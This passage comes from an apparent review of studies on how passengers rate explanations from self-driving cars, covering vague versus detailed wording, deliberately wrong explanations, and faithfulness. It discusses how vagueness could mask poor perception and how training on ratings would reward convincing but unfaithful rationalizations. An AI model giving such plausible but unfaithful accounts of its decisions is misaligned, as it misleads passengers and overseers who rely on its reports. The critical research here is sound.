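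The evidence on passengers' wish to take over is weaker. This wish did not differ significantly between the two detailed rides. The paper reports a significant difference between the vague ride and the one with many errors, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. But the published average ranks give a p-value of about 0.017 before correction for multiple comparisons and about 0.05 after it, so this difference is borderline.

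The paper also concludes that passengers prefer detailed explanations when perception is nearly perfect. However, passengers did not have to choose between the two kinds of explanation, and a safety difference of 0.04 points is no evidence of a preference. The written comments give the conclusion some support. Ten comments described the explanations on the ride with few errors as plausible, compared with two for the vague ride. Eleven comments called the explanations on the vague ride vague or unintelligible.

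### When vagueness helps

The vague explanations would have been worded the same whether the perception system made no mistakes or dozens, so the ratings for the vague ride can apply to a car with good perception or bad. Passengers felt just as safe with detailed explanations when perception was good, so being vague has no benefit in that case. With bad perception, average anxiety was 2.81 for vague explanations and 3.93 for detailed ones. A manufacturer that cared only about keeping passengers calm would therefore have the most reason to be vague when its perception system was at its worst.

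One participant wrote that with general words "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car seemed to understand more because the vague wording left out details that might have been wrong. In the ride with many errors, another participant trusted the car's judgement less because it had misidentified the vehicles around it.

Each kind of explanation had its own route through the same simulated town, so differences between rides could come from traffic or cornering rather than wording. Five comments described the driving as aggressive on the ride with many errors, compared with one on the vague ride. Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that the study also had no ride without explanations, so it can't show that any of the explanations made passengers feel safer than they would have felt without one.

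### Identical driving, wrong words

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with the routes by keeping the driving identical. They made short CARLA videos of a car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an object falling off the vehicle ahead. Online, 232 participants, many of them students, each watched nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. One explanation was correct, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong, for example by telling participants that the car was merging right because of a cyclist while they watched it brake for a pedestrian.

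The researchers excluded three situations in which the car had not driven perfectly. The table shows the results for the other 24. Ratings run from 0 to 10, and the last row shows the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control.

| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
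| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Every difference between versions was significant (p < 0.001). People disliked wrong explanations, and a wrong reason alone also lowered their rating of the car's driving by about one and a half points, although the car drove in exactly the same way.

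Some of the wrong descriptions were of actions that would have caused a crash if the car had taken them. These lowered confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than harmless errors did. The effect on comfort was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.07), though the paper's discussion treats it as established.

These effects do not seem to have extended to participants' general trust in autonomous cars, which did not change significantly between the start and end of the experiment, even though two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. But participants did report understanding less well why such cars make their decisions.

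The study isolates the effect of wrong explanations, but it can't show whether they do more damage than bad driving, because the car drove competently in all 27 videos. Participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability (about 3.9 versus 3.5 on a five-point scale). Kaufman and colleagues suggest that this may only be because the accuracy varied and the driving didn't, which gave participants little reason to think about bad driving.

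### Is it a mistake to doubt the driving?

Whether passengers are right to rate a car's driving lower because of a wrong explanation depends on how the car works. If one network produces both the text and the path from the same images, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may also have misjudged the scene when planning its path. In Alpamayo-1.5, a false sentence can also change the path directly. In either case, passengers have reason to doubt the driving even after a few seconds of it going well.

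If a separate program produces the commentary by watching the car from outside, its mistakes show little about the driving. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, warns that voice assistants and animated characters in cars often work this way, though designers present them as the car itself. Passengers who don't know how the assistant connects to the driving system can't tell whether its errors indicate a problem with the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the two systems, so that passengers can see when the car is still driving well despite faulty explanations, but add that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

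### What ratings can and can't establish

Passenger ratings are good evidence of whether an explanation is hard to follow, whether it comes too late, and whether people notice when it contradicts what is happening on the road. Designers of passenger displays need to know these things, and the Kaufman experiment provides strong evidence that visible errors reduce passengers' confidence.

These results are weaker evidence about how people will behave, because participants in both studies could say they wanted to take control but could not actually take it. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that what drivers later delegate, how closely they monitor the car and how they respond to its limits show more about reliance than favourable ratings do. Feng also cites research in which passengers rated a car's conversation well while trying to get around its refusal to speed.

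Passengers' ratings can't show that an explanation is faithful, because passengers don't see what caused the car's decision. If a car brakes only because of the brake lights ahead but says it braked for a visible pedestrian, it will on average get the same ratings as a car that gives the same explanation and did brake for the pedestrian.

Kaufman and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it described the scene and the manoeuvre accurately. They wrote even the correct explanations to fit the videos, so the best-rated explanations in the study were rationalizations.

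In the Oxford ride with many errors, the car's explanation for moving off was that the traffic light was switched off. This was unfaithful, because the car did not move off for that reason. But a real car might misread a green light in this way and move off as a result. The same explanation would then be a faithful account of a faulty decision, and passengers would probably find it just as alarming. Training a car's explanations on passenger ratings would therefore penalize faithful accounts of errors and reward convincing but unfaithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, and give the example of a judge relying on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

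Explanations without content may also reassure people. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people food recommendations from a program, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Omeiza and colleagues cite the study as evidence that empty explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones.

People react to false explanations when they can recognise them, and driving makes that fairly easy, since anyone can see that a pedestrian isn't a cyclist. Kaufman's participants could also compare explanations, because they saw each scene with a correct one at some point, whereas a passenger in a real car hears only one. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a study of language models that suggest news headlines, found that deliberately unfaithful explanations reduced trust when people ranked answers against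 each other, but not when they rated them on a scale.

Reading more closely doesn't seem to help much either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's stated reasoning affect what comes next. They took language models' solutions to simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. Eighty graduates then tried to pick which of four sentences had changed the later one when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test is fairly hard, because the sentence that matters can be filler. In the published example it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contains no information about the problem. But passengers who judge a car's reasons by their content would be making the same kind of guess.

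Developers still offer ratings as evidence that explanations are trustworthy. In a study for the driving model *UniDrive* (2026), 25 people compared its explanations with another model's and chose UniDrive's as more trustworthy 82% of the time. The paper calls the results "compelling evidence" that people perceive the explanations as more reliable. That is a fair description of their preference, but the participants had no way to check whether the explanations reflected the model's decisions. The problem is worse for people who can't see the scene. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between satisfaction with a robot guide dog's explanations and trust in the robot. A blind user who hears "Chair on left, moving right" may be satisfied and trust the robot without being able to check that there is a chair.

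It is an open question whether passengers care about faithfulness once they know about it. Hardin found no research on how people react to learning that the voice in the car is separate from the system that drives it. He proposes an experiment in which participants ride with assistants that are unconnected, partly connected or fully connected to the driving system, and some participants are told during the drive which kind they have. Hardin suggests that researchers could fake all three kinds of connection in the short term.
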